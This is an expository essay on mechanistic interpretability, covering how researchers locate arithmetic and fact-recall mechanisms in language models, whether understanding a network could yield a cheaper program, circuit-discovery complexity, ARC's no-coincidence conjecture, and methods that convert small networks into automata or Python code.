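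*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that the model uses for ordinary addition and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours. They represent numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, much like the small networks that add modulo 113. A neuron with a period of 10 would look like a rule about last digits if studied alone, so some of the rules in the bag may be pieces of a single procedure.

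These 28 neurons are only part of the explanation. On one set of questions about what time it will be in a given number of hours, the model was right 86% of the time. When the researchers switched off all the other neurons in that layer, it was still right 79% of the time. But when they switched off only the 28, it was still right 48% of the time. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that the phrase "the addition circuit" is misleading, because the circuit consists of several parallel computations that are each ambiguous and give a clear answer only together. According to the paper, the circuit is a reason to trust the model on new sums as long as the model keeps using it and it keeps controlling the output. Nobody can yet predict from the weights when those conditions will hold.

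### Facts that follow no rule

Factual recall may be even harder to explain, because facts often have no pattern to discover. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. They collected the names of 1,500 athletes and narrowed the lookup down to five early MLP layers. They ran these layers as a separate small model, which named the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set.

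The researchers had located the computation and could read its result from the activations with a simple linear calculation. But by their own account, they mostly failed to explain how the five layers turn a name into a sport. No single layer or small group of neurons did this alone. The layers also had to work together, which ruled out the explanation that each one repeated the same lookup.

One possible reason is that there is nothing more to explain. Knowing that Michael Jordan played basketball doesn't help you guess what sport Babe Ruth played. A list of unrelated facts can't be replaced by a shorter rule, the way a table of sums can be replaced by the rule for addition. The DeepMind team suggested treating these early layers as a lookup table and studying how the rest of the model uses their output. This is sensible if the interesting reasoning happens later, but predicting how often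 the model answers factual questions correctly would still require knowing what the table contains.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that when a model recalls a stored fact, several independent mechanisms each contribute to the answer and the model adds up their contributions. When the prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in, one mechanism might raise the scores of everything connected with the Colosseum while another raises the scores of country names. "Italy" would then score highest because both mechanisms raise its score.

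In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) instead constructed MLPs to store facts they chose. They describe the mechanisms behind fact storage in trained models as "still unclear". Their construction shows one way an MLP can store facts, but a trained model might use another.

### Rewriting the input inside the model

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues report a more encouraging result in an August 2026 preprint, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They replaced a language model's internal representation of its input with a readable formula, and the model answered almost as well as before.

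The formula has to represent order as well as content. If a model represented a sentence by adding up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would be identical. McCoy and colleagues therefore pair each word, or filler, with a role such as subject or object. The vector for the whole input is

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where f is the vector for a filler, r is the vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. The researchers decide which roles to use. Their method, called DISCOVER, then adjusts the filler and role vectors, W and b until E is as close as possible to the model's own activations.

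Because the formula is a sum, a researcher can edit one part of the input and leave the rest alone. In the simplest case, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent the letters A, B and C, and the vector (3, 1) represents the list "CA". To change the second letter to B, the researcher subtracts (0, 1) and adds (0, 2), which gives (3, 2), the vector for "CB". In a language model, the same operation changes all the numbers in a vector with thousands of entries.

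The researchers tested this most thoroughly on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weights model from OpenAI, with six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. When they replaced the activations for the variable part of the input in every layer, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. They then tried 31 kinds of edit, 100 times each, and the answer changed as intended in 90.3% of cases on average. For example, in −2 + 3 × −4, changing the internal 3 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. The researchers could also move an adjective from a sentence's object to its subject, so that "The economists stopped the polite tourists" became a sentence about polite economists.

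This is strong evidence that GPT-OSS represents fillers and roles in roughly this form and uses them to produce its answers. Except in arithmetic, the formula also worked for many combinations it had not been fitted to, so it captures something more general than a list of words in particular positions.

But the formula covers only how the model represents the input. GPT-OSS's own weights still have to turn this representation into an answer, and McCoy and colleagues leave that step to future work, along with how the model produces the representation. For example, GPT-OSS gets 76% of the problems right on the logic task, and nobody could derive that figure from the formula without running the model. DISCOVER also computes each layer's vectors directly from the input, so a mistake in one layer's approximation can't affect the next layer's. The small loss of accuracy is therefore not evidence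 against errors growing from layer to layer.

The formula may also include information that the model doesn't use. If a network tracks only each letter's distance from the start of a list, a formula that records the distance from both ends can fit the network just as well. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they wanted to know whether networks have this kind of structure at all, not exactly which version they have. Their edits therefore don't settle the uniqueness problem that Méloux and colleagues raised.

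McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activation at the full stop. The network reproduced 71% of complex sentences exactly from the activations in GPT-OSS's middle layer, but 96% from the formula's version of those activations. They conclude that the model follows the symbolic structure only approximately, and that the formula removes the noise. A description without that noise is easier to read, but it may leave out what causes the model's mistakes.

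### Useful tools or full understanding

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these difficulties. The study of athletes had already made the DeepMind team less hopeful about reverse-engineering whole models. In 2025, the team reported weak results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on an autoencoder's features. The team then put less effort into autoencoders, and later that year it argued for "pragmatic" interpretability. Pragmatic researchers start from a concrete safety problem, measure progress on it, and use the simplest method that works, whether or not it explains the model.

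For this purpose, many of the problems described above matter less. A probe that reliably catches harmful requests is useful even if nobody knows how the model represents harm. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants prediction and control may not need a unique explanation. But a method without an explanation behind it may stop working without warning when the inputs change.

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, replied to the DeepMind team that full understanding is still worth pursuing, citing those models' simpler circuits as progress. Christiano wants to pursue it because he sees a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he wants an alternative to be ready.

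There is also a general argument that good explanations exist. A network that had only stored its training examples would fail on new ones, so a network that does well on new examples must have learned something simpler than its training data. This is a good reason to expect some structure in the weights. But people might not be able to understand the shortest description of that structure, and the argument doesn't apply to facts the network has stored.

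Christiano argues from the history of science instead. When people notice a surprising pattern, such as simulated billiard balls gathering on one side of the table, someone nearly always works out why eventually. He thinks neural networks are very likely no different in principle. But he puts the chance that an explanation can be found with little more effort than it took to find the behaviour at less than 50%.

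Autoencoders did worse than linear probes at certain tasks, but linear probes can't predict GPT-5.6's success rate either, so these results don't show which view is right. The greater difficulty for those who want full understanding is that nobody has yet derived such a rate from the weights of any large language model.

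## Why might understanding a network make its task cheaper to compute?

A full explanation of a large language model would let us answer questions such as how often it fails. Some researchers expect it would also give us a different program that does the model's job. In a public debate in September 2023, Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, made this his test of understanding. He said that someone who knew the algorithms inside a language model could write a Python program that did the model's job decently, without training any network. He thought some of those algorithms would be new to us, as the fast Fourier transform once was.

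Bushnaq was talking only about understanding. His opponent in the debate warned that once a model exists as ordinary code, a compiler can optimise it module by module to make it faster, which might accelerate AI development dangerously.

The argument that understanding a network reduces the computation needed for its task has three premises. The first is that a trained network works because it contains structure simpler than its weights. The second is that people or software can find this structure and write it down as a procedure. The third is that the procedure can skip unnecessary work the network does. A faster procedure could exist without anyone being able to find it, and even a successful search may take more work than it saves.

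### What the fast Fourier transform saves

The Fourier transform turns n measurements, such as samples of a sound, into the strengths of n frequencies. Each strength is a weighted sum of all the measurements:

X_k = x₀ + x₁ω^k + x₂ω^(2k) + … + x_(n−1)ω^((n−1)k), where ω = e^(−2πi/n)

Computing the n sums separately takes about n² steps. A network layer without a nonlinear function would do exactly this, with the n² powers of ω as its weights. But the sums overlap. With four measurements, two of them are

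X₀ = x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃

X₂ = x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − x₃

X₀ and X₂ both use the sums x₀ + x₂ and x₁ + x₃. We can compute each sum once, then add the two to get X₀ and subtract the second from the first to get X₂.

The fast Fourier transform applies this trick repeatedly. It splits the measurements into even-numbered and odd-numbered ones, transforms each half, and combines the results in about n steps. Each half is transformed the same way, until only single numbers remain, which takes log₂ n rounds. For 1,048,576 points, the total is about 21 million steps (n·log₂ n), some 50,000 times fewer than the 1.1 trillion (n²) needed for the direct calculation. Apart from rounding, both methods give the same results.

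So a layer of a network could in principle do far more computation than necessary, and its weights would show signs of this, because the n² weights take only n different values, in a regular pattern. A layer of random weights has no such pattern and no comparable shortcut.

But the fast Fourier transform came from mathematics. Gauss used a version of it around 1805, and Cooley and Tukey published the modern one in 1965. Someone who studied the layer's weights today could recognise the Fourier transform and look up the fast method, but the weights implement only the slow one. The network that adds modulo 113 is similar, since most of the saving came from recognising a rule that the researchers already knew. In 2023 it was also the only reverse-engineered network Bushnaq could think of where he would concede that people probably had the right explanation. Neither case is an example of people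 learning an algorithm from a network, which is what he predicts.

### How much simpler than the weights?

Bushnaq expects networks to have simple structure because they do well on data they weren't trained on. He compares GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, with a polynomial that has as many coefficients. A polynomial fitted to GPT-3's training text would reproduce that text but fail on everything else, because it would be little more than a lookup table.

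A network can behave as if it had far fewer weights than it does, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. In the six-weight network for the distance between x and y, doubling either neuron's input weights and halving its output weight leaves every output unchanged. The weights can therefore vary in two independent ways without changing the function, so the network effectively has four adjustable constants instead of six.

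Statisticians use such counts to judge whether a model is too complicated for its data. A standard criterion, the Bayesian information criterion, charges a model with k constants and m data points a penalty of

(k/2) · ln m

With 10,000 data points, the penalty is 27.6 for six constants and 18.4 for four. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, corrects the criterion for models whose weights can change without any effect. According to Bushnaq, training finds solutions that are far simpler by this corrected measure than you would expect from their number of weights.

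This is a good reason to think that weights are redundant, but it doesn't tell us by how much. A description a tenth as long as GPT-3 would still contain 17.5 billion numbers. Such a description might not be a step-by-step procedure, and Bushnaq calls that part of his view a leap of faith. Part of his argument also fits current language models less well. He stresses that networks generalise even when they have more weights than data points, but current language models train on many more tokens than they have weights. Their weights are already shorter than the text, so good performance on new text doesn't require a description shorter than the weights.

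Any program that replaces a network must be long enough to hold the facts the network stores. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li used controlled sets of facts to measure this capacity and found that a model can hold 2 bits of knowledge per weight, even when each weight is stored in only 8 bits. By their estimate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style models, and a calculation that memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take about 1 trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

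At 2 bits per weight, a model with 32 billion weights can hold up to 64 billion bits, or 8 gigabytes. If unrelated facts fill that space, nobody can compress them into a page of Python. Bushnaq accepts that language models contain such facts and, like the DeepMind team that studied athletes, would set them aside as stored data and focus on explaining the rest of the model.

Knowledge that is hard to compress can still be fast to look up. An ordinary program can find one entry in a sorted list of a billion facts with about 30 comparisons, whereas a dense model with 32 billion weights uses all of them for every token. Replacing the model with such a program could therefore save the most work on the knowledge that is hardest to compress. However, a database needs an exact key. A user may ask about Denmark's capital or about the city with the Little Mermaid statue, and the program has to work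 out that both questions are about Copenhagen. Much of a language model's computation may go into steps like this one, and nobody has a short procedure for them.

The rest of the model may not have a short explanation either. Nikankin and colleagues found many heuristics for arithmetic, which has much simpler rules than language. There may also be a middle outcome, in which an explanation exists and would teach a lot to anyone who absorbed it, but is far too long for a person to write or check.

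### Short programs and fast programs

Even a very short description of a network might not save any time. Chess players have tables of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, which take up about 18 terabytes. A short program can recompute these tables from the rules of chess, so they have a very short description. But running that program takes a vast amount of computation, while looking up a position takes a fraction of a second. Some of a network's weights may likewise store results that would be slow to derive again. The argument from generalisation concerns only the length of a description, so it gives no direct reason to expect one that is fast to run.

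Training may also have removed much of the waste already. A model has a fixed number of weights, and a weight that does nothing useful could be used to reduce errors instead. A long training run will therefore probably put most weights to some use.

This reply is stronger for weights than for operations. Ordinary training of a dense model lowers its error but not the number of operations per token. A model with 32 billion weights uses the same 64 billion FLOPs on a token that finishes a stock phrase as on one that supplies the key step of a proof. A weight may matter for only one token in a million, but the model still multiplies by it every time. The experiment by Tigges and colleagues is consistent with this, since the model lost little when they switched off its weakest neuron activations. But one has to compute an activation to know that it is weak. To save work, a procedure would have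 to predict which neurons it can skip, using less computation than skipping them saves.

Hardware also makes it harder for a replacement procedure to run faster than the network. AI chips are built for multiplying large matrices. On Nvidia's widely used H100, the matrix units do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at peak, while the general-purpose units do about 67 trillion 32-bit operations. A procedure that can't use the matrix units would need about 15 times fewer operations to match the network's speed. Code with many branches runs even slower, because the general-purpose units work in groups that carry out the same instruction together, and part of a group sits idle whenever its members need different instructions.

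Running the slower method on faster hardware can cancel a modest saving in steps, but not a large enough one. For a Fourier transform of 64 points, the fast method takes 384 steps instead of 4,096, about 11 times fewer. The slow method would still finish first if it could use the matrix units and the fast method couldn't. For a million points, the fast method would be about 3,500 times faster even with that disadvantage.

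Bushnaq asked for a program that does a decent job. A small trained network can do a decent job too, so the fair comparison is with whichever equally good network uses the least compute. If the Python program wrote about as well as a network with 100 million weights, it would have to use fewer than 200 million FLOPs per token to be an improvement. A program that failed this comparison could still show that its author understood how language models work.

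### Can anyone find the procedure?

People tried for decades to hand-write programs that process language. Machine translation, for example, began with dictionaries and grammar rules written by experts, moved to statistics learned from translated texts, and switched to neural networks around 2016. Each change replaced human descriptions of language with learned ones. Linguists' descriptions of languages are never complete, since speakers keep producing exceptions.

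Bushnaq draws a different lesson from this history. Programmers in 2005 knew how to store facts in a database but couldn't write a program that talks, so GPT-3 must contain algorithms that nobody knew then. On this view, the hand-written systems failed because programmers lacked those algorithms, and we can look for them in a trained network. This is a fair reply, because copying a working machine is different from inventing one. But the hand-written systems would also have failed if competent language use needs millions of small rules that no team could write down, so their failure doesn't show which explanation is right.

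His opponent thought that building an understandable system from scratch, with language models helping to write the code, would be easier than reverse-engineering an existing one. Bushnaq answered that neither language models nor people could write a program as good as GPT-3. He was judging the models of 2023, which were much worse at programming than today's.

A search for unknown algorithms also needs methods that don't assume the answer. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that the faster circuit discovery methods, which scale to large language models, generally work from the top down. The researcher specifies an algorithm and looks for components that carry it out, so the search can't find an algorithm that nobody specified. Researchers have used bottom-up searches mostly on toy models.

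Bushnaq compares understanding a network to recovering a laptop's software from a record of its transistors. A useful method would translate the whole record into something like program code, rather than ask whether a single transistor belongs to the web browser, and the same translation would work for many programs. He expects a similar translation to exist for networks. But he kept his ideas about it vague because he worried that others could misuse them, so his audience could not judge how promising they were.

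In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examined how hard such searches are in principle. They studied multilayer perceptrons and defined a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that produces the network's output without the rest. A small circuit that did this for all inputs could replace the network with less computation. A network of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ such sets to check, too many to try one by one, so a practical search would need a faster method, if one exists.

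Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size for a single input is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it once, but nearly all experts believe that no method can find one quickly in every case. Finding one that is sufficient for every input is harder, because checking a proposed circuit then means comparing it with the network on every possible input. Complexity theorists call this level of difficulty Σ₂ᵖ.

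| What the search has to find | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit below a given size that reproduces the output | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A set of neurons below a given size whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A circuit of any size that reproduces the output, and one neuron it can't do without | Fast method exists | Unknown |

Finding the smallest circuit is hard even when the network is shallow. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out fast methods that always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and fast methods that can be made to come within any chosen percentage of its size.

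The easy search in the table meets a weaker demand by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form a sufficient circuit, and the neuron whose removal caused the change is one the circuit needs. This takes at most one run of the network per neuron, but the circuit may contain many superfluous neurons and may fail on other inputs. A well-known automated method removes components in much the same way, and Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why it finds interesting circuits that are often neither minimal nor reliable.

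These results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out a procedure that needs less computation. A trained network may be much easier to search than the worst network of its size. Adolfi and colleagues grant this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. They also note that the single-input problems can be translated into a standard logic problem, for which existing programs often work well in practice.

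Two further gaps matter for saving computation. First, a circuit twice as large as the smallest one could still take far less computation than the network, and the results on approximation don't rule out a method that guarantees a circuit of that size. Second, the replacement doesn't have to be part of the network. The rule for adding modulo 113 isn't a subset of the neurons, so a proof about subsets doesn't show how hard that rule is to find.

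Cryptography implies a more general limit. If its usual assumptions hold, some networks have structure that no one with realistic computing power can find, even when all the weights are public.

### Do surprising results always have a reason?

Some networks can hide their structure, but training does not necessarily produce such networks. One argument that ordinary networks are explainable draws on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, calls the no-coincidence principle. It holds that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it.

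One of his examples is the number e^(π√163), which is

262537412640768743.99999999999925…

Number theory gives a reason, though not an obvious one, why this number is within a trillionth of a whole number. The number is the sum of a series that starts with two whole numbers, 640320³ and 744, and all the later terms are tiny.

Smaller surprises can happen for no reason. Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰, added them to a million and got 1,006,441, which happens to be prime. Only about 7% of numbers of that size are prime, but nobody would look for an explanation. He limits the principle to sufficiently natural statements, and adds that on average, the greater the coincidence, the easier it is to explain.

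The principle is based on experience. In *Opinion 90*, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger calls the belief that every coincidence has a reason unproved and unprovable, and says most of his colleagues take it for granted. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) argues that mathematicians' experience of finding good reasons is strange, given complexity theory's results on how hard proofs can be to find.

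The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about circuits, which are sequences of logic gates that act on bits. A circuit is reversible if different inputs always give different outputs. A reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

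For a circuit that behaves randomly, P would be an outrageous coincidence. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. A random output does so once in 1,024 cases, so one would expect about 1,000 of these inputs to break the property. The chance that none does is

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

or about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. Yet some circuits have the property for a plain reason. If a circuit simply flips every bit, an input ending in zeros always gives an output ending in ones.

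ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking algorithm V, which receives a circuit and a string of advice about it, such that

- for every circuit with property P, some reasonably short advice makes V accept the circuit;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

"Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the length of the advice grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The advice represents the reason a circuit has the property, but it doesn't have to be a proof, because V may wrongly accept a few circuits that lack the property. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means, roughly, that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof that none exists. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false. ARC's version could still be true, because it requires only evidence that separates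 the special circuits from nearly all random ones.

The conjecture's exact wording matters. In an earlier version, the surprising property was that a circuit outputs 1 for every input. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) dropped that version partly because V could pass by running the circuit on a few random inputs, without using its structure. There is little direct evidence for the current version. Eric Neyman of ARC reports that in experiments, small circuits with property P had very obvious structure. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because small circuits have little room for structure that isn't obvious.

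ARC cares about this because a trained network is also surprising: its error is far lower than that of a network with random weights. One could object that the low error is no coincidence, because training selected the weights for it. ARC's Jacob Hilton accounts for selection by counting cases. If it takes 10 bits to specify a case, there are 1,024 cases, and an event with a probability of 1% should occur in about 10 of them without any special reason.

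Applied to networks, the principle separates facts from procedures. Suppose a network's weights can take 2²⁰ different settings. One of these settings will probably match any given sequence of 20 coin tosses, and the match needs no explanation beyond the choice of setting. If the network also predicted the next 20 tosses, there would have to be a reason. On this reading, the principle implies an explanation shorter than the facts themselves only when a model succeeds at more than recalling what it has memorised.

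Even if the conjecture is true, it supports only part of the argument that understanding a network would let us do its task with less computation. The advice may be as long as the circuit or longer, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand it. Under the conjecture, someone who has the right advice can check it quickly, but finding it may still be slow. Christiano treats finding and checking as separate bets in *Returning to ARC*. A reason for a network's low error also doesn't have to provide a faster way to produce the network's outputs. It is more closely related to answering questions about the network without running it many times.

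### When would the search pay for itself?

Searching for a procedure that takes less compute is worthwhile only if people use the result enough. The number of tokens needed to recover the compute used in the search is that compute divided by the saving per token. Training a dense model takes about 6 FLOPs per weight for each token of training text, three times as many as running it. Suppose the search takes as much compute as the training did, and the result halves the compute needed to run the model. Each token then saves 1 FLOP per weight, so recovering the compute used in the search takes six times as many tokens as the training text contained. For 10 trillion training tokens, that is 60 trillion, or 600,000 for each of 100 million users. A popular model could reach this, but one that a better model replaces after a few months might not.

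A developer could also put the effort this search takes into better architectures or training a smaller model, which are more direct ways to save computation. Coarse knowledge of a model, such as which layers contribute least, may be enough to reduce its computation, while the detail needed to predict its failures may not save any.

The effort of the search is easier to justify if the result is general. The Fourier algorithm works for every set of measurements, so the effort of discovering it is now negligible when spread over all its uses. An equally general procedure for some part of language processing could go into every later model, which would make even a very large search effort worthwhile. If the search instead produces a long list of rules specific to one model, developers would have to repeat most of the work for the next model.

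## Can a trained network be rewritten as an ordinary program?

Software can turn some trained networks into programs without a person working out what the networks do. The methods below work on small networks, and the ones for transformers also need a network designed for conversion, so none can translate an existing language model.

### Recurrent networks as finite-state machines

The oldest methods apply to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol, the network updates its state, a fixed-length list of numbers that holds everything it retains about earlier symbols. If only a few differences between states matter, a finite-state machine can replace the network. The machine is a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol, and marks each state as accepting or rejecting.

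For example, a machine can check whether a string contains an even number of zeros and an even number of ones. It needs four states, one for each combination of even and odd counts. Every 0 changes whether the count of zeros is even, and every 1 does the same for the count of ones. The string 0110 has two of each, so the machine ends in the even-even state and accepts it.

This is one of seven standard test languages. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) recovered the correct machine for each language from a trained network in under two seconds. They used L*, a learning algorithm from 1987 that relies on two kinds of test. The first checks whether the network accepts a given string, which takes a single run. The second compares a proposed machine with the network and must find a string on which they disagree,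 if one exists.

The second test is hard because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues therefore divide the network's possible states into regions and treat each region as one state of a second, rougher machine. When the two machines give different answers for a string, running the network shows which is wrong. L* corrects the proposed machine if the error is there, and if the rougher machine is wrong, the software splits a region and continues.

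Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on random languages that a machine with 10 states and three letters can recognise. The largest networks had two layers with 500 state numbers each, or about 2.3 million weights. The machines extracted from them had 10 states, which fit in a table with 30 entries, and agreed with the networks on at least 99.9% of test strings, even strings of 1,000 letters. By the usual count of two operations per weight, the network needs about 4.5 million operations per letter, while the machine needs one lookup. The researchers timed the extraction but did not compare how much computation the network and the machine need to run. The difference is so large because the network was far too big for its task. The researchers also already had the smaller program, since they had used it to generate the training data.

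The method works less well when a network has learned something messier than its task. One network recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the extraction found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which contain no @ sign. After about three minutes, L* had proposed a machine with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training examples, and the extraction produced no usable machine within its 400-second limit. It still exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. But a faithful program would have to reproduce those errors, which may make it very long.

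The table also becomes very large for language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a machine that keeps an exact record of just the last two tokens needs 2.5 billion states. A transformer can refer back to thousands of tokens.

### From weights to Python code

A program with variables can be much shorter than a table of states. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented MIPS, a method that converts small recurrent networks into Python programs. One of its tasks is to add two ten-bit binary numbers.

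MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly in testing. For binary addition, it found one with two state numbers, a layer of four neurons, and about 30 weights. At each step, the network reads one bit of each number being added, starting with the lowest, and outputs one bit of the sum.

MIPS then simplifies the weights. Different weights can compute the same function, so it searches for an equivalent set in which the state numbers interact as little as possible. It also rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

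Next, MIPS records the network's states while the network processes examples. For binary addition, 10,000 recorded states form four tight clusters, which suggests that the network stores two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways to assign the labels 00, 01, 10 and 11 to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

The network's update rule is now a table with 16 rows, for four states and four possible pairs of new bits. MIPS looks for the shortest formula that reproduces each column. One of the two remembered bits turns out to be the output and the other the carry. Both depend only on how many ones there are among the old carry and the two new bits:

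| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New carry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 if the number of ones is odd, and the new carry is 1 if there is more than one. MIPS completes the program by putting these two formulas into a loop over the ten positions. To add 6 (0110) and 3 (0011), the program works from right to left. The first position has one 1, so the program outputs 1 and carries 0. The next two positions each have two ones, counting the carry, so it outputs 0 and carries 1 both times. The fourth position has only the carry, so it outputs 1. The result is 1001, or 9.

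The program adds numbers in base two by carrying, the same method children learn in school for ordinary numbers. Michaud and colleagues translated it by hand into Dafny, a language for checking software, and proved that it adds every pair of ten-bit numbers correctly.

If a network stores whole numbers instead of bits, its states form a regular grid. Suppose one number in the state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can rewrite the values as 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 and increased by 0.2. It then searches for a formula that uses these whole numbers.

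MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, meaning it produced a program with 100% accuracy for each. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model when the researchers ran the comparison in January 2024, solved 30 by writing code from examples. Both solved 19 tasks, only MIPS solved 13, only GPT-4 Turbo solved 11, and neither solved the remaining 19.

GPT-4 Turbo saw one pair of ten-element lists and had three attempts, while each network that MIPS worked from had trained on batches of 4,096 sequences for at least 10,000 steps. The researchers had also removed any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. They say the benchmark can't show that MIPS is better than a language model, which can write many kinds of program that MIPS can't. Current models are also much better at programming than GPT-4 Turbo, so the comparison mainly shows that the extraction works on some tasks.

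Judging by their dimensions, the networks for the 32 solved tasks all had fewer than 1,000 weights. Even at this size, a small change to a task could make the method fail. MIPS solved binary addition but not addition in base three, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4. In some failures, the states were too noisy to form a clean grid, and a few wrong entries in the table were enough to keep MIPS from finding an exact formula. In others, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network used continuous quantities, while MIPS is designed for discrete ones.

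The searches also grow quickly. Three remembered bits give eight clusters and 40,320 possible labellings, and four bits give about 21 trillion. For whole numbers, MIPS tries only formulas with at most six symbols, unless the rule is linear. A larger version would need a way to narrow these searches.

### Fitting formulas to parts of a network

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It usually balances accuracy against length, because a long enough formula can fit almost anything. It works best with few variables, so to apply it to a network, researchers first need parts with few inputs and outputs.

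In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) extracted formulas from trained graph networks, which suit physical systems made of many interacting objects. One part of the network computes a "message" for each pair of objects, such as two planets, and another part combines the messages each object receives. During training, the researchers encouraged the network to use as few numbers as possible in each message. They then fitted formulas to each part separately and recovered known force laws.

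They also applied the method to a simulation of dark matter and found a formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the masses of nearby structures. This is the clearest case here of a trained network leading people to a new formula. But the formula is an approximate relationship between a few physical quantities, which is much simpler than a procedure with many steps. The approach also depends on researchers knowing how to divide the problem into parts, such as pairs of objects, and nobody knows a comparable division for most of what a language model does.

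### Transformers designed for conversion

RASP is a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. One operation selects positions in a sequence, as attention does, and another combines the values found there. A compiler called Tracr turns RASP code into transformer weights. The reverse is much harder. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) saw no clear way to turn an arbitrary transformer into RASP, so they restricted training to transformers that can be translated directly.

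In these networks, the running vector has a separate slot for each named variable, and every component writes its result to a new slot. An attention head reads particular variables and attends to exactly one position, chosen by a fixed rule. Each MLP reads two variables, so a table can list its output for every possible input. Training starts with probabilities for the different rules each component could use, then gradually concentrates the probability on a single rule. Software then converts the rules into Python code that does exactly what the network does.

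One small program completes sequences such as "a1b2b2a", where the answer is 1 because 1 followed the earlier a. The program needs two attention heads. At each position, the first head copies the symbol just before it. The second finds a number whose copied symbol is "a" and outputs that number. The program was right on every test sequence.

Friedman and colleagues then trained networks with up to three layers and eight heads per layer on seven tasks, such as sorting or reversing a string of at most eight symbols. Accuracy was above 99% on five tasks, but only 76% on listing symbols by frequency. The programs were often longer than necessary. One sorting program, from a two-layer network, had about 300 lines and used many partial rules. For example, one head attends to a 1 when filling the early positions and to a 4 when filling the later ones. A person can write a sorting program in RASP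 with two layers and one head. Such a collection of rules may be hard to understand even when each rule is readable, as with the arithmetic heuristics in language models.

The method also worked on real text. One task was to find names of people, places and organisations in news articles, measured by F1, which accounts for both missed names and false alarms. The program scored 76.1, a small ordinary transformer scored 70.5, and giving each word its most common label scored 66.2.

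The restrictions greatly reduced accuracy with longer inputs and larger vocabularies. In the hardest setting, the converted networks were more than 50 percentage points less accurate than ordinary transformers. Friedman and colleagues think training is the main problem, because for many tasks they could write by hand a perfect program of the permitted kind that training did not find.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with symbolic regression. In its Discrete Transformer, attention heads only copy numbers from one position to another, and small MLPs, each with two inputs and one output, do the arithmetic. After training, software tests whether each head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always copies the largest or smallest of the last few numbers. It fits a formula to each MLP, then works backwards from the output and keeps only the parts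 that contribute.

The raw code can look nothing like the rule. In one task, the network has to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted code contains constants such as 0.41, 3.57 and −0.56, but after algebraic simplification and rounding it becomes

y = a + b − 2ab

where a and b are the two bits. If both are 1, the result is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, as it should be.

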